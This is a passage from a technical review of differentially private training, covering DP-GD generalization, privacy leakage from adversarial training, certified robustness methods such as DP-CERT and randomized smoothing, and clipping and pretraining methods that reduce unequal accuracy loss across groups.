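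Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD*, find that privacy noise can lower test error. In their network, a neuron hardly responds to small inputs and responds fully only above a threshold. Without privacy noise, the feature stays below the threshold while the network memorizes the noise in its training examples, and test error stays at 11% or more. Privacy noise can push a neuron over the threshold, after which it learns the feature quickly. If training stops early enough, the test error is at most 1%.

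The simulation used 1,000 training examples and 2,000 dimensions. At S ≈ 0.22, networks trained with and without noise both had almost perfect accuracy. At S ≈ 0.075, accuracy was 100% with noise and 95% without it, and at S ≈ 0.045 it was 95% with noise and 75% without it. These results fit the theory well. For q = 3 and ignoring constants, the theory predicts that noise helps when S is between about 0.03 and 0.1.

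However, the noise in the simulation gives little privacy. Shi and colleagues do not state a privacy budget for it, but their privacy lemma gives ε ≈ 42 after 100 steps at the lowest S, for δ = 10⁻⁵. The theorem also requires d to be at least m⁴n², which would be 10¹⁴ dimensions for the simulation's 100 filters and 1,000 examples.

The two theories reach opposite conclusions for overlapping values of S, apparently because the noise affects training differently in each. Ding and colleagues stop training before the accumulated noise outweighs the initial weights, so the noise cannot determine what the network learns. Shi and colleagues start with very small weights and take steps large enough for the noise to push some neurons over the threshold almost immediately.

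Xu and Chen attribute their disagreement with Shi and colleagues to dimension, and describe their own theory as one for moderate dimensions. The type of neuron probably matters too. Xu and Chen's neurons respond fully to any positive input, so they have no threshold for noise to push them over. Their theory also includes clipping, which Shi and colleagues leave out.

Shi and colleagues measured only clean accuracy. The noise that helps a neuron learn the feature also stays in its weights, and nobody has tested whether the resulting network is easier or harder to attack than one trained without noise.

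## How can a model be trained to be both private and robust?

The usual way to make a network robust is adversarial training. At every step, an attack such as PGD alters the training images to raise the loss, and the network learns from the altered images with their correct labels. This is difficult to do privately because adversarial training can make a model reveal more about its training data, and because the altered images may give each record more influence than the privacy guarantee allows.

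### Leakage from adversarial training

*Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) tested six ways of training robust models. All six made membership inference easier than ordinary training did, so an attacker could more reliably tell whether a particular record was in the training data. Leakage depended on the size of the perturbations used in training, the network's capacity and how well its robustness carried over to new images.

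*Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning* (Hayes, 2020) gives the likely reason that adversarial training weakens privacy. Adversarial training teaches a network to give the same answer throughout a small region around each training image. The network does this less reliably around images it has not seen, so an attacker can use the difference to tell which images were in the training set.

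More leakage is not inevitable, however. Hayes analyses a linear classifier on data in which every feature has mean μ in one class and −μ in the other. The measure of leakage is the loss gap, which is the average loss on new data minus the average loss on the training data. Let s be the standard error of a feature's average over the training set, which shrinks as the set grows. It follows from Hayes's formulas that adversarial training with an l∞ size of r widens the loss gap when

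e^(−r²/2s²) · cosh(rμ/s²) > 1,

and narrows it when the left side is below 1. If there is so little data that s is at least μ, the left side is always below 1 and the robust classifier leaks less. With more data, a small r makes it leak more. The effect reverses again once r exceeds 2μ, but an attacker that strong can make each class look like the other, so the classifier has nothing reliable to learn.

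Experiments on real images have mostly shown the harmful effect. On CIFAR-10, Hayes found that membership inference always worked better against adversarially trained versions of a ResNet-18 than against the ordinary version.

*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) found a similar conflict with a different attack, model inversion. This attack tries to reconstruct typical training images of a class, such as the face of one person in a face-recognition system. Across several defences, robust accuracy predicted leakage almost perfectly (R² = 0.95). Each percentage-point reduction in successful reconstructions came with a loss of 0.31 to 5.4 points of robust accuracy, depending on the size of the adversarial attack. The researchers then reversed adversarial training by teaching a ResNet-152 to rely on fragile features that people cannot see. The share of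 successful reconstructions fell from 84% to 6.5%.

That experiment is good evidence that robust features help this attacker, but it provides little evidence about DP-SGD, which none of the defences used. Differential privacy limits the influence of one record, whereas model inversion recovers what many photographs of the same person have in common.

### Averaging the copies before clipping

DP-SGD can limit the leakage of individual records during adversarial training, as long as the altered images do not increase a record's influence. Suppose a program makes three altered copies of an image and treats the four versions as separate examples. Clipping limits each gradient to length C, so together the four can move the sum by up to 4C. The noise would have to be four times as large to give the same privacy guarantee.

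The solution is to average the gradients of all the versions first and clip the average. If xᵢ⁰ is the original image and xᵢ¹ to xᵢᴷ are its copies, record i contributes

clip_C( (1/(K + 1)) · Σⱼ ∇L(xᵢʲ) )

to the batch sum. The length of this contribution is at most C however many copies there are, so the noise and the privacy budget stay the same. De and others introduced the technique in 2022 to improve the accuracy of private models, under the name "augmentation multiplicity".

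The copies can be random or adversarial. An attack on a training image uses only that image and the current parameters, which are already private, so the image still affects the update through only one clipped gradient. A copy that blended two people's images would break the guarantee, because each person's record would then affect two clipped gradients.

The technique preserves privacy but requires more computation. Private training already needs a separate gradient for each example, and every copy adds another. If PGD makes the copies, each of its steps also needs a gradient with respect to the image. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* lists these time and memory demands among the main obstacles to combining the two methods. Replacing each original image with a single adversarial version requires less computation, an approach Wu and colleagues attribute to Bu and others.

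### What does the combination cost?

In 2022, Hayes and colleagues trained a three-layer convolutional network on MNIST in four ways. The private versions used C = 1, ε = 3.8 and δ = 10⁻⁵, and adversarial training used 40-step PGD with an l∞ size of 0.3. The table gives clean accuracy.

| Training images | Without privacy | With privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.03% | 96.10% |
| Adversarial | 99.20% | 94.43% |

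Adversarial training slightly improved the ordinary network's accuracy but lowered the private network's by 1.7 points, which means about 43% more mistakes. It also improved robust accuracy slightly less in the private network. The difference in robust gains was larger on CIFAR-10, where the private networks had ε = 8.

Hayes and colleagues' analysis of logistic regression suggests that privacy and robustness each raise the loss, and that the two increases add up when a model is trained for both. In their upper bound on the loss, an attack of size r reduces the margin between the classes by r, and privacy noise adds terms proportional to the number of dimensions. The only term that involves both makes the bound smaller. But they do not claim that their bounds are tight, so the true combined increase could be larger.

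Bu and Zhang added adversarial training to their private linear classifiers on SimCLR features of CIFAR-10. They trained against l∞ changes of size 2/255 and tuned the learning rate and clipping norm for robustness. The table compares these models under PGD attacks at r = 4/255 with models they tuned but did not adversarially train.

| Privacy | Clean, tuned only | Clean, adversarial training | Attacked, tuned only | Attacked, adversarial training |
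|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 2 | 89.69% | 90.46% | 68.85% | 75.56% |
| ε = 4 | 90.91% | 91.12% | 70.21% | 77.73% |
| ε = 8 | 91.22% | 91.70% | 71.08% | 78.62% |
| None | 94.29% | 93.42% | 53.56% | 83.07% |

Adversarial training raised robust accuracy by 7 points for the private model (ε = 2) and by almost 30 points for the ordinary one. The private model was 15 points ahead with tuning alone but 7.5 points behind after adversarial training, and 13 points behind at r = 8/255 (54% against 67%). The advantage that Bu and Zhang report for private models therefore holds only against ordinary models that have not been adversarially trained.

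Under l2 attacks, by contrast, privacy barely reduced the accuracy of adversarially trained models. After adversarial training at size 0.25, the private model at ε = 2 was 70.5% accurate under an attack of size 0.5, and the non-private model was 71.2% accurate. But adversarial training did not help the private model. With tuning alone, it was 72.0% accurate under the same attack, and under an attack of size 1 it was 46% accurate, compared with 39% after adversarial training. Some of Bu and Zhang's results suggest that their attacks changed stored features instead of pixels. If so, none of these figures applies to an attacker who alters photographs.

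### A problem that provably needs more data

In *Robust and Private Learning of Halfspaces*, Ghazi, Kumar and colleagues (2021) prove that learning both privately and robustly can be harder than doing either alone. A half-space classifier predicts one of two classes from the sign of a weighted sum of the d input features. In their setting, every input has length at most 1, and some half-space classifies the inputs correctly even after any l2 change of size ρ, the margin. A robust learner must find a classifier that is nearly always right after changes of size 0.9ρ.

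The table shows how many training examples this takes for a fixed ε when d is at least 1/ρ², leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Goal | Examples needed | With ρ = 0.1 and d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust only | 1/ρ² | 100 |
| Private only | 1/ρ² | 100 |
| Both, with a small δ | √d/ρ | 1,000 |
| Both, with δ = 0 | d | 10,000 |

More features require more data only when the model must be both private and robust. The lower bound of √d/ρ on the amount of data applies only to learners that output a half-space, but the bound for δ = 0 applies to any kind of classifier.

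The proof for δ = 0 starts from the fact that a high-dimensional space has exponentially many directions that are nearly perpendicular to each other. Each direction w defines a dataset of two points: 1.01ρ·w, labelled positive, and its mirror image, labelled negative. The positive point for one direction lies within 1.8ρ of the negative point for any other, so the regions of radius 0.9ρ around them overlap. No classifier can label both points correctly after changes of size 0.9ρ, so each direction needs its own classifier.

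A private learner needs many records to do this. Replacing all n records turns the data for one direction into the data for another, and it changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^(εn), up to a constant in the exponent. So a learner that usually finds the right classifier for every direction must, on the data for any one direction, output each of the wrong classifiers with probability at least about e^(−εn). These probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so n must be at least about 1/ε times the logarithm of the number of directions. That logarithm is proportional to d, so the bound on n is proportional to d/ε.

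The argument fails if the classifier need not be robust, because one half-space can then work for many directions. A randomly chosen half-space classifies both points correctly for roughly half of the directions.

The result concerns worst-case data, and real images may be easier. Ghazi and colleagues also give a practical algorithm, which repeatedly sums the training examples that the current half-space misclassifies or nearly misclassifies and adds noise to the sum. It needs no clipping, because every input has length at most 1. On MNIST and on USPS, another set of handwritten digits, their models withstood adversarial changes better than neural networks trained with DP-SGD.

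### Proving robustness by a vote

Adversarial training prepares a network for particular attacks and proves nothing about others. Randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of an input, gives a proof, and it can turn any classifier into a robust one if the classifier copes well with noise. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation τ. If p_A is the probability of the most common label and p_B that of the runner-up, no change with an l2 length below

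R = (τ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With p_A = 0.9, p_B = 0.1 and τ = 0.25, this radius is 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.32.

The proof doesn't depend on how the classifier works. An attacker who moves the input by a distance t also moves the cloud of noisy copies by t. Because the cloud is Gaussian, the probability of the top label is then at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − t/τ), and the probability of any other label is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + t/τ). These two bounds meet when t equals R, where both are one half in the example.

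Nobody can compute p_A and p_B exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates them from a sample. Wu and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance of a wrong certificate. Even if every copy gets the same label, the lower bound on p_A is only 0.9993, so the radius cannot exceed about 3.2τ, or 0.80 for τ = 0.25.

Smoothing does not weaken the privacy guarantee, because it only post-processes the trained model, but it makes each prediction much slower. The certificate also guarantees less under other norms. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so an l2 radius of 0.25 guarantees protection only against l∞ changes of up to about 0.0045, or 1.2/255.

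### DP-CERT

A network trained only on clean images usually classifies noisy ones badly, so smoothing it gives weak certificates. DP-CERT, the method that Wu and colleagues propose, trains the network privately on noisy copies of its training images:

1. Draw a random batch, as in DP-SGD.
2. Make K copies of each image with Gaussian noise of standard deviation τ, and keep the original.
3. Average the loss over the original and its copies, adding a penalty for unstable predictions if desired.
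4. Compute one gradient per record from this average and clip it to length C.
5. Add up the clipped gradients, add the privacy noise and update the parameters.
6. After training, classify new images by randomized smoothing with the same τ.

The noise added to the images in step 2 makes the network robust, and the noise added to the gradients in step 5 protects the records. Wu and colleagues count only the gradient noise towards the privacy guarantee.

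They tested the method at ε = 3, with K = 2 for the small convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and K = 1 for the pretrained vision transformer on CIFAR-10. The table gives clean accuracy and then certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 0.25, both for τ = 0.25.

| Training | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1%, 83.6% | 89.3%, 55.5% | 94.8%, 9.5% |
| DP-SGD | 98.1%, 88.3% | 85.9%, 53.2% | 89.7%, 3.3% |
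| DP-CERT, Gaussian copies | 98.1%, 95.7% | 84.8%, 75.8% | 87.6%, 41.8% |
| DP-CERT, adversarial copies | 98.1%, 96.0% | 84.0%, 75.9% | 87.9%, 44.3% |

Training with one noisy copy of each image raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 3.3% to 41.8% and lowered clean accuracy by only about 2 percentage points. However, Wu and colleagues measured clean accuracy without smoothing, while the certified accuracy is that of the smoothed classifier, which may be less accurate on unattacked images.

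Plain DP-SGD beat ordinary training on MNIST but not on Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10, both certified less than 10% of the test set, which is the share a network would certify if it gave every noisy image the same label. The higher figure for ordinary training on CIFAR-10 is therefore not evidence that privacy harmed robustness.

The experiments also leave out a non-private network trained on noisy copies. Such training improves certified accuracy without privacy too, so DP-CERT's lead over ordinary training doesn't show that privacy leaves certified accuracy unreduced. In Bu and Zhang's l∞ experiments, the private model did worse than the non-private one once both had adversarial training, and the same could happen here if both were trained on noisy copies.

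More image noise allows larger certified radii but makes images harder to recognize. On CIFAR-10, raising τ from 0.25 to 1 lowered certified accuracy at radius 0.25 from 41.8% to 25.4%, while the average certified radius rose from 0.25 to 0.30. On MNIST at τ = 0.25, the average radius was 0.74, close to 0.80, the largest radius that 10,000 votes can certify at that noise level. Raising τ to 0.5 increased the average radius to 1.25.

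Wu and colleagues tried three more elaborate alternatives to plain Gaussian copies, but none was consistently better. The first attacks the smoothed classifier to make adversarial copies, the second penalizes differences between the predictions for an image and for its noisy copies, and the third directly rewards a large certified radius. Adversarial copies helped on CIFAR-10 at τ = 0.25 but did worse at τ = 0.5 and τ = 1, and they take far longer to make. Using more copies per image made little difference. Wu and colleagues recommend plain Gaussian copies for training from scratch and the penalty on differing predictions for fine-tuning, where it gave the best clean accuracy of the four methods.

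### Differential privacy for pixels

The first certificates of this kind came from the mathematics of differential privacy, which has caused some confusion about what they protect. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) introduced a defence called PixelDP, which treats a single image as the database and its pixels as the records. PixelDP adds random noise to the image or to one of the network's early layers, which makes the network's scores differentially private with respect to the pixels.

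Write (ε′, δ′) for this pixel-level budget, to keep it apart from the privacy budget for training. For every change up to the chosen attack size, the definition implies that

average score for a class ≤ e^(ε′) · average score after the change + δ′.

The same holds with the two images swapped. An attacker can therefore lower the top class's average score only so far, and raise the others only so far. The top class is sure to stay on top if its score exceeds

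e^(2ε′) · (highest other score) + (1 + e^(ε′)) · δ′.

At ε′ = 0.5 and δ′ = 0.01, a runner-up with an average score of 0.1 requires a top score above 0.30.

The radius formula for randomized smoothing is much tighter than PixelDP's condition. With noise of τ = 0.25 on the pixels and average scores of 0.9 and 0.1, PixelDP's condition can certify changes of up to about 0.10, using the standard formula for Gaussian noise and the best choice of ε′ and δ′. With the same noise and vote probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the smoothing formula gives 0.32. PixelDP could nevertheless protect networks that were too large for earlier certified defences, including Google's Inception network for ImageNet.

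PixelDP does not protect the training data. Lecuyer and colleagues train the network with its ordinary loss and optimizer, without clipping gradients or adding noise to them. They describe their use of differential privacy as "completely different and orthogonal" to private training. If a hospital applied PixelDP to a classifier that had memorized its patients' scans, the classifier would still reveal those scans.

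Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Robust Privacy* that certified robustness can protect the privacy of a model's users. Suppose a health service recommends insulin partly on the basis of a user's body mass index. Someone who sees the recommendation and knows the user's other details can narrow down the index. If the recommendation provably stays the same for all values within a radius R of the true index, that person cannot use it to tell the true value from the others, apart from a small chance of error. In one test, the range of values consistent with an answer had a median length of 23.5 without smoothing and 30.0 with it.

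Smoothing also reduced the success rate of a model inversion attack from 73% to 4%. With less noise, the smoothed model kept 98.4% accuracy and the attack succeeded 21% of the time. DP-SGD reached a similar attack success rate only at 61.7% accuracy. This result seems to conflict with the 2026 finding that robust models are easier to invert because the two studies assume different attackers. Jin and colleagues' attacker sees only predicted labels, which smoothing makes less informative, while the other study's attacker has the whole model and could skip the smoothing. Jin and colleagues present their method as an addition to private training.

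### Methods before and after DP-CERT

Three earlier methods combined private training with certificates, and all are more complicated than DP-CERT.

*Heterogeneous Gaussian Mechanism* (2019) introduces SecureSGD, which adds PixelDP's robustness certificate to private training. SecureSGD spreads the noise unevenly across the entries of a vector. The paper also extends the standard formula for Gaussian noise to privacy budgets above 1.

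*Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning* (Phan, Thai and colleagues, 2020) introduces StoBatch, which adds noise to the training images once, before training starts. StoBatch makes adversarial examples from these noisy images, so the examples are private through post-processing, and the privacy budget does not grow with the number of training steps. The drawback is that the noise has to hide an entire image. In the part of the network that learns features, the scale of the noise grows with the number of pixels multiplied by roughly the number of hidden units. StoBatch also uses the noise in several layers to compute its robustness certificate.

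TransDenoiser, which Tang and others proposed in 2022, adds an image-denoising network to a pretrained classifier. The design follows Microsoft's *Denoised smoothing*, a way of certifying the robustness of existing classifiers without retraining them. To protect the training data, TransDenoiser adds noise to gradients with respect to the input.

On CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues report certified accuracy up to 2.5 times that of TransDenoiser, the strongest of the three older methods, at the same privacy budget. They copied the older methods' results from Tang's paper instead of rerunning those methods. TransDenoiser used a different pretrained network, so some of the improvement may come from their vision transformer rather than their training method.

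No direct successor to DP-CERT seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, and Jin and colleagues still cite it as the example of combining private training with certification. Recent work has mostly extended pixel-level methods. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (2024) certifies defences that process an image more than once, for example to decide which parts matter before classifying it. Each pass uses some of the pixel-level budget, and the rules for combining private computations give the total. Two passes with noise of τ = 0.35 use about as much of the budget as one with τ = 0.25. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) applies similar accounting to diffusion models, which remove noise from an image in many small steps.

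Only *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* analyses DP-SGD and test-time noise together, as a single random procedure. Protecting only the training data and protecting only the test input are special cases of this analysis. Its certificates cover both the records an attacker plants during training and the later changes to an input that exploit them. DP-CERT instead gives separate guarantees for the privacy of a training record and the stability of a prediction.

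## How can the unequal loss of accuracy be reduced?

Private training tends to reduce accuracy more for groups whose examples have large gradients, because a single clipping norm removes more of those examples' influence. Several researchers have therefore changed the clipping rule. Others start from a network pretrained on public data, so that it has less to learn during private training.

### A clipping norm for each group

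*Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (Xu, Du and Wu, 2020) gives each group its own clipping norm, based on gradients rather than group size, because groups of the same size can lose different amounts of accuracy. On a Dutch census dataset with equal numbers of men and women, DP-SGD lowered accuracy by 15 points for men and 5 for women, and the men's records had much larger gradients.

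Their analysis looks at one batch and asks how far clipping and noise move a group's average gradient from its true value. For a single gradient coordinate and a simpler kind of noise, the expected error for group k is at most

(1/bₖ) · [C/ε + Σ max(0, |gᵢ| − C)],

where bₖ is the number of the group's examples in the batch and ε is the budget for that step. The first term comes from noise and the second from clipping. A higher C reduces the clipping error but increases the noise, so the best value is higher for groups with large gradients.

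Their algorithm, DPSGD-F, changes each training step as follows:

1. In each group, count the gradients longer than a base norm C₀ and those that are not.
2. Add Gaussian noise to the counts. Use them to estimate qₖ, the share of group k's gradients longer than C₀, and q, the same share for the whole batch.
3. Set the group's clipping norm to Cₖ = C₀ · (1 + qₖ/q).
4. Clip each gradient to its group's norm and add up the results.
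5. Add noise with standard deviation σ times the largest Cₖ, then update the parameters.

Suppose C₀ = 1 and 40% of the gradients in a batch are longer than C₀. A group gets a clipping norm of 3 if 80% of its gradients are longer than C₀, and 1.5 if 20% are. If every gradient in the batch is longer than C₀, all groups get 2C₀, so the method only doubles the clipping norm.

The counts use little of the privacy budget because one record changes them by at most 1. In their experiments, Xu and colleagues used about 0.01 of ε on the counts and made up for it by stopping training 19 steps early, out of about 12,800.

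The table shows the accuracy lost to private training on MNIST with only 500 examples of the digit 8, at ε = 6.55. The reweighting method weights each group in inverse proportion to its size.

| Method | All digits | Digit 2 | Digit 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD, C = 1 | 10.8 points | 7.1 | 68.1 |
| DP-SGD, C = 3 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 20.1 |
| DP-SGD, C = 5 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 11.0 |
| Reweighting by group size | 15.0 | 15.1 | 15.1 |
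| DPSGD-F, C₀ = 1 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 4.3 |

Reweighting cut the accuracy loss on the 8s from 68 points to 15, but it more than doubled the loss on the 2s and lowered overall accuracy. DPSGD-F did much better, but some of its gain came from larger clipping norms. On the full MNIST dataset, where the digits are about equally common and there was little inequality to remove, it still cut the overall loss from 4.9 points to 2.4. The fairest comparison is with DP-SGD at C = 3, because the largest group norm in DPSGD-F was also close to 3, so the two methods added similar noise. Accuracy on the 8s fell by 20 points with the uniform norm and by 4 with group norms. Compared with DP-SGD at C = 5, DPSGD-F was half a point less accurate overall but nearly 7 points more accurate on the 8s.

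DPSGD-F also narrowed the gap in accuracy loss on Dutch census data from 30,000 men and 10,000 women. DP-SGD lowered accuracy by 8.6 points for men and 24.0 points for women, while DPSGD-F lowered it by 2.8 and 4.4 points.

The method has two less obvious drawbacks. It requires a group label for every training record, which an organization may not have or may not be allowed to collect. It also protects the groups unequally, because the noise is scaled to the largest clipping norm. A group with half that norm gets roughly half the ε, which means stronger privacy, while the group with the largest gradients, often the rare one, gets only the stated guarantee.

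The MNIST result is also puzzling. A batch of 256 contains two or three 8s on average, while the noise added to each count has a standard deviation of 8. The estimated share of long gradients among the 8s should therefore be close to random at any single step, and the noise could even make a count negative. Xu and colleagues do not explain how they handle such cases.

### Scaling every gradient by the same factor

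Esipova and colleagues don't use group labels. They attribute the gap mainly to clipping changing the direction of the batch gradient. Multiplying all the gradients by the same number would leave the direction unchanged.

An existing method, DPSGD-Global, does this with a second threshold Z, which should be at least as large as any gradient. It multiplies each gradient by C₀/Z, so none ends up longer than C₀, and it discards any gradient longer than Z. But discarded gradients may come mostly from rare groups. The version that Esipova and colleagues propose, DPSGD-Global-Adapt, shortens these gradients to C₀ instead:

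ḡᵢ = gᵢ · C₀/Z if ‖gᵢ‖ ≤ Z, and ḡᵢ = gᵢ · C₀/‖gᵢ‖ otherwise.

The method also adjusts Z during training. At each step it counts the gradients longer than τ_Z·Z, where τ_Z is a tolerance, adds noise to the count and divides by the batch size to get a share b̃. It then updates

Z ← Z · exp(b̃ − η_Z),

where η_Z controls how fast Z falls. With η_Z = 0.1, Z shrinks by about 10% if no gradient exceeds the threshold and grows by about 22% if 30% of them do. The count needs so little of the privacy budget that ε stays the same to three significant digits.

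In the earlier example, nine common gradients of (1, 0) and one rare gradient of (0, 9) sum to (9, 9). Ordinary clipping at 1 changes the sum to (9, 1). Global scaling with Z = 9 and C₀ = 1 changes it to (1, 1), which keeps the original direction but is much shorter. Compared with clipping, the model makes the same progress on the rare example but only a ninth as much on each common one. Raising the learning rate ninefold would restore the unclipped step of (9, 9), but it would also multiply the noise by nine.

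The two cases of the scaling rule combine into (C₀/Z) · gᵢ · min(1, Z/‖gᵢ‖). Apart from adjusting Z automatically, DPSGD-Global-Adapt is therefore ordinary DP-SGD with clipping norm Z and a learning rate multiplied by C₀/Z. A well-tuned DP-SGD with a high clipping norm and a low learning rate might do nearly as well.

Esipova and colleagues compared the methods with a DP-SGD baseline with C = 1. The figures are again points of accuracy lost, averaged over five runs.

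| Method | MNIST, digit 2 | MNIST, digit 8 | CelebA, no glasses | CelebA, glasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | 8.9 | 57.9 | 9.3 | 15.7 |
| DPSGD-F | 8.5 | 24.9 | 4.0 | 10.0 |
| DPSGD-Global | 7.4 | 22.2 | 2.7 | 7.2 |
| DPSGD-Global-Adapt | 6.0 | 18.8 | 1.6 | 5.2 |

Global scaling improved accuracy for every group here, so it did not narrow the gap at the expense of the common groups. The 8s still lost almost 19 points of accuracy. DPSGD-F left a gap of 16.4 points between the two digits on MNIST, compared with 1.5 in its inventors' own tests. The cause is unclear, though the networks differed and the unstable counts may have contributed.

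Xu and Chen cite two clipping rules proposed in 2025. SoftAdaClip is a smooth form of clipping, and bounded adaptive clipping puts limits on a clipping norm that changes during training.

### A separate estimate for each group

For simple statistics, Rosenblatt, Stoyanovich and Musco (2023) propose an easier remedy, called stratification, in *A Simple and Practical Method for Reducing the Disparate Impact*. It computes a private estimate for each group and then combines the estimates in proportion to group size. Each person belongs to only one group, so the privacy budgets do not add together, and each group's estimate can use the full ε.

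Suppose a hospital wants the average of a measurement between 0 and 1 for 9,000 patients in group A and 1,000 in group B, at ε = 1. The noise has a scale of 1/9,000 for group A's average and 1/1,000 for group B's. The overall average weights these estimates by 0.9 and 0.1, so each contributes noise of scale 1/10,000. A single estimate from all 10,000 patients would need noise of that scale only once. Combining the two group estimates adds it twice, independently, so the standard deviation of the total noise is √2 times as large, or √k times as large with k groups.

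That factor is the worst case in Rosenblatt and colleagues' analysis. It often matters little, because the privacy noise in a large dataset is small compared with sampling error. In the example, the combined noise has a standard deviation of 0.0002, while the sampling error is 0.003 if the measurement has a standard deviation of 0.3.

The method needs group labels and publicly known group sizes. Rosenblatt and colleagues also applied it to three generators of private synthetic data, where it reduced the differences between groups with little loss of overall quality. They did not test it on DP-SGD. Training a separate classifier for each group would be possible, but a small group's classifier would have to learn even the features shared with other groups from that group's few examples. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* found that separate generators could put a minority at a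 disadvantage under strict privacy.

### Starting from public data

A pretrained network already recognizes many useful features, so private training can be short. *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (Berrada, De and colleagues, 2023) reports that starting from a pretrained network can make private models nearly as accurate as ordinary ones without widening the differences in accuracy between groups.

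They pretrained networks on either ImageNet-21K, a public set of 14 million labelled photographs, or JFT, a Google collection of 4 billion web images. They then fine-tuned the networks privately on four other datasets. The table gives the AUC-ROC in percent for the two sets of chest X-rays and accuracy for the other two datasets.

| Dataset | Pretraining | Private, ε = 1 | Private, ε = 8 | Without privacy |
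|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, X-rays | ImageNet-21K | 86.3 | 89.2 | 90.0 |
| MIMIC-CXR, X-rays | ImageNet-21K | 76.4 | 79.5 | 81.1 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 kinds of object | JFT | 86.8 | 88.5 | 89.9 |
| Places-365, kinds of scene | JFT | – | 58.2 | 60.8 |

Berrada and colleagues measured inequality on MIMIC-CXR by dividing patients by age, sex and race and subtracting each subgroup's AUC-ROC from that of the whole population. Over 20 runs at ε = 8, these gaps were about the same for private and ordinary models. The comparison varied more for small subgroups, but on average private training had no effect on the gaps at any subgroup size. Results on CheXpert were similar.

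This is good evidence that large differences between groups are avoidable, but AUC-ROC can miss a loss of accuracy at the threshold a doctor would use. In the tests of Demelius and colleagues, it missed a wider accuracy gap on the Adult dataset.

It is also uncertain whether pretraining explains the small differences. Berrada and colleagues found equally small differences in models they trained from scratch on smaller datasets. They suggest that the size of the differences depends on whether the private model is about as accurate as a good non-private one. By contrast, Demelius and colleagues could not remove the gap on MNIST or CelebA by tuning.

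Batch size is another possible explanation. The X-ray models used batches of 4,096 with σ = 0.91 for ε = 8. A group that makes up 1% of the data has about 41 examples in a batch of that size, and their clipped gradients can sum to as much as 45 times the standard deviation of the noise in any one direction. In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's MNIST experiment, the clipped gradients of the 8s could sum to only about three times the noise's standard deviation.

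### How similar are the public and private data?

Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022) argue in *Position* that the usual experiments make public pretraining look better than it would be in practice. Every class in CIFAR-10 also appears as a label in ImageNet, so a network pretrained on ImageNet has already learned to recognize cats and airplanes, and private training only has to adapt it to smaller pictures. For sensitive data, there may be no public dataset this similar.

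Pretraining helps a great deal when the public and private data are similar. Tramèr and colleagues note that the best private model trained on ImageNet alone reached only about 39% accuracy at ε = 8, while pretraining on web images made more than twice that accuracy possible at ε = 1. One result from Berrada and colleagues supports the objection. Training only the last layer worked about as well as training the whole network on ImageNet, but the other datasets required full training. They suggest that JFT, the pretraining dataset, may resemble ImageNet more than it resembles the others.

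Their X-ray results partly address the objection, since X-rays look very little like the objects in ImageNet-21K. Tramèr and colleagues raise two other objections that these results do not address. First, differential privacy during fine-tuning does not protect people whose pictures are in the pretraining data, and images on the public web can still be sensitive. Second, the best pretrained models may be too large for users to run themselves, so people would have to send their private data to an outside company.

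Xu and Chen tested the effect of dissimilar data by rotating images. They pretrained networks on the ordinary MNIST or CIFAR-10 training images, then rotated the test images and used one part for private fine-tuning and the rest for testing. The table gives overall accuracy after fine-tuning at ε = 3.

| Rotation | MNIST | CIFAR-10, small network | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 99% | 70% | 91% |
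| 22.5° | 97% | 59% | 66% |
| 45° | 94% | 51% | 43% |
| 67.5° | 94% | 49% | 37% |

Of the two models, the ResNet did far better on unrotated photographs but worse from 45° onwards. In Xu and Chen's theory, rotation mixes the features of the two classes. If u₁ and u₂ are the features of classes 1 and 2 in the public data, rotation by an angle θ makes the private feature of class 1 cos θ · u₁ + sin θ · u₂. Beyond 45°, this feature is closer to u₂ than to u₁, so the pretrained network starts by predicting the wrong class. Pretraining can then be worse than starting from random weights.

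But in the theorem, the angle affects only the part of the loss bound that shrinks with further training. The theory therefore predicts a slow start rather than a permanent loss of accuracy, although a limited privacy budget may not allow enough steps to recover. The experiment also has no non-private network for comparison. The two test sets contain 10,000 images each, so fine-tuning used fewer than that, and a non-private ResNet might also relearn rotated photographs poorly from so few. Berrada and colleagues had more than 200,000 X-rays for private training and a far larger pretraining set, which may be why a greater change in the data did less damage. The rotation test did not measure accuracy by group.

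### Freezing most of the network

DP-SGD adds noise to every parameter it trains, including those that contribute little. Xu and Chen propose freezing the less useful ones in stages:

1. Begin a round of private training.
2. At chosen rounds, rank the weights by absolute size.
3. Freeze a fixed percentage with the lowest ranks, and continue private training on the rest.

In one experiment with a LeNet on MNIST at ε = 1, freezing 77% of the weights at each of the first three of ten rounds raised accuracy from 95.1% to 96.7%, or about a third fewer mistakes. Freezing needs no group labels. It also uses none of the privacy budget, because the ranking that determines which weights to freeze depends only on weights that are already private.

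Freezing weights reduces the number of coordinates that receive noise. With 23% of the weights still in training, the total length of the noise is about half what it is without freezing, and clipping may also remove less of the useful gradient. Xu and Chen say that freezing improves the feature-to-noise ratio, but by their definition the ratio would stay the same, since it uses the noise in a single coordinate.

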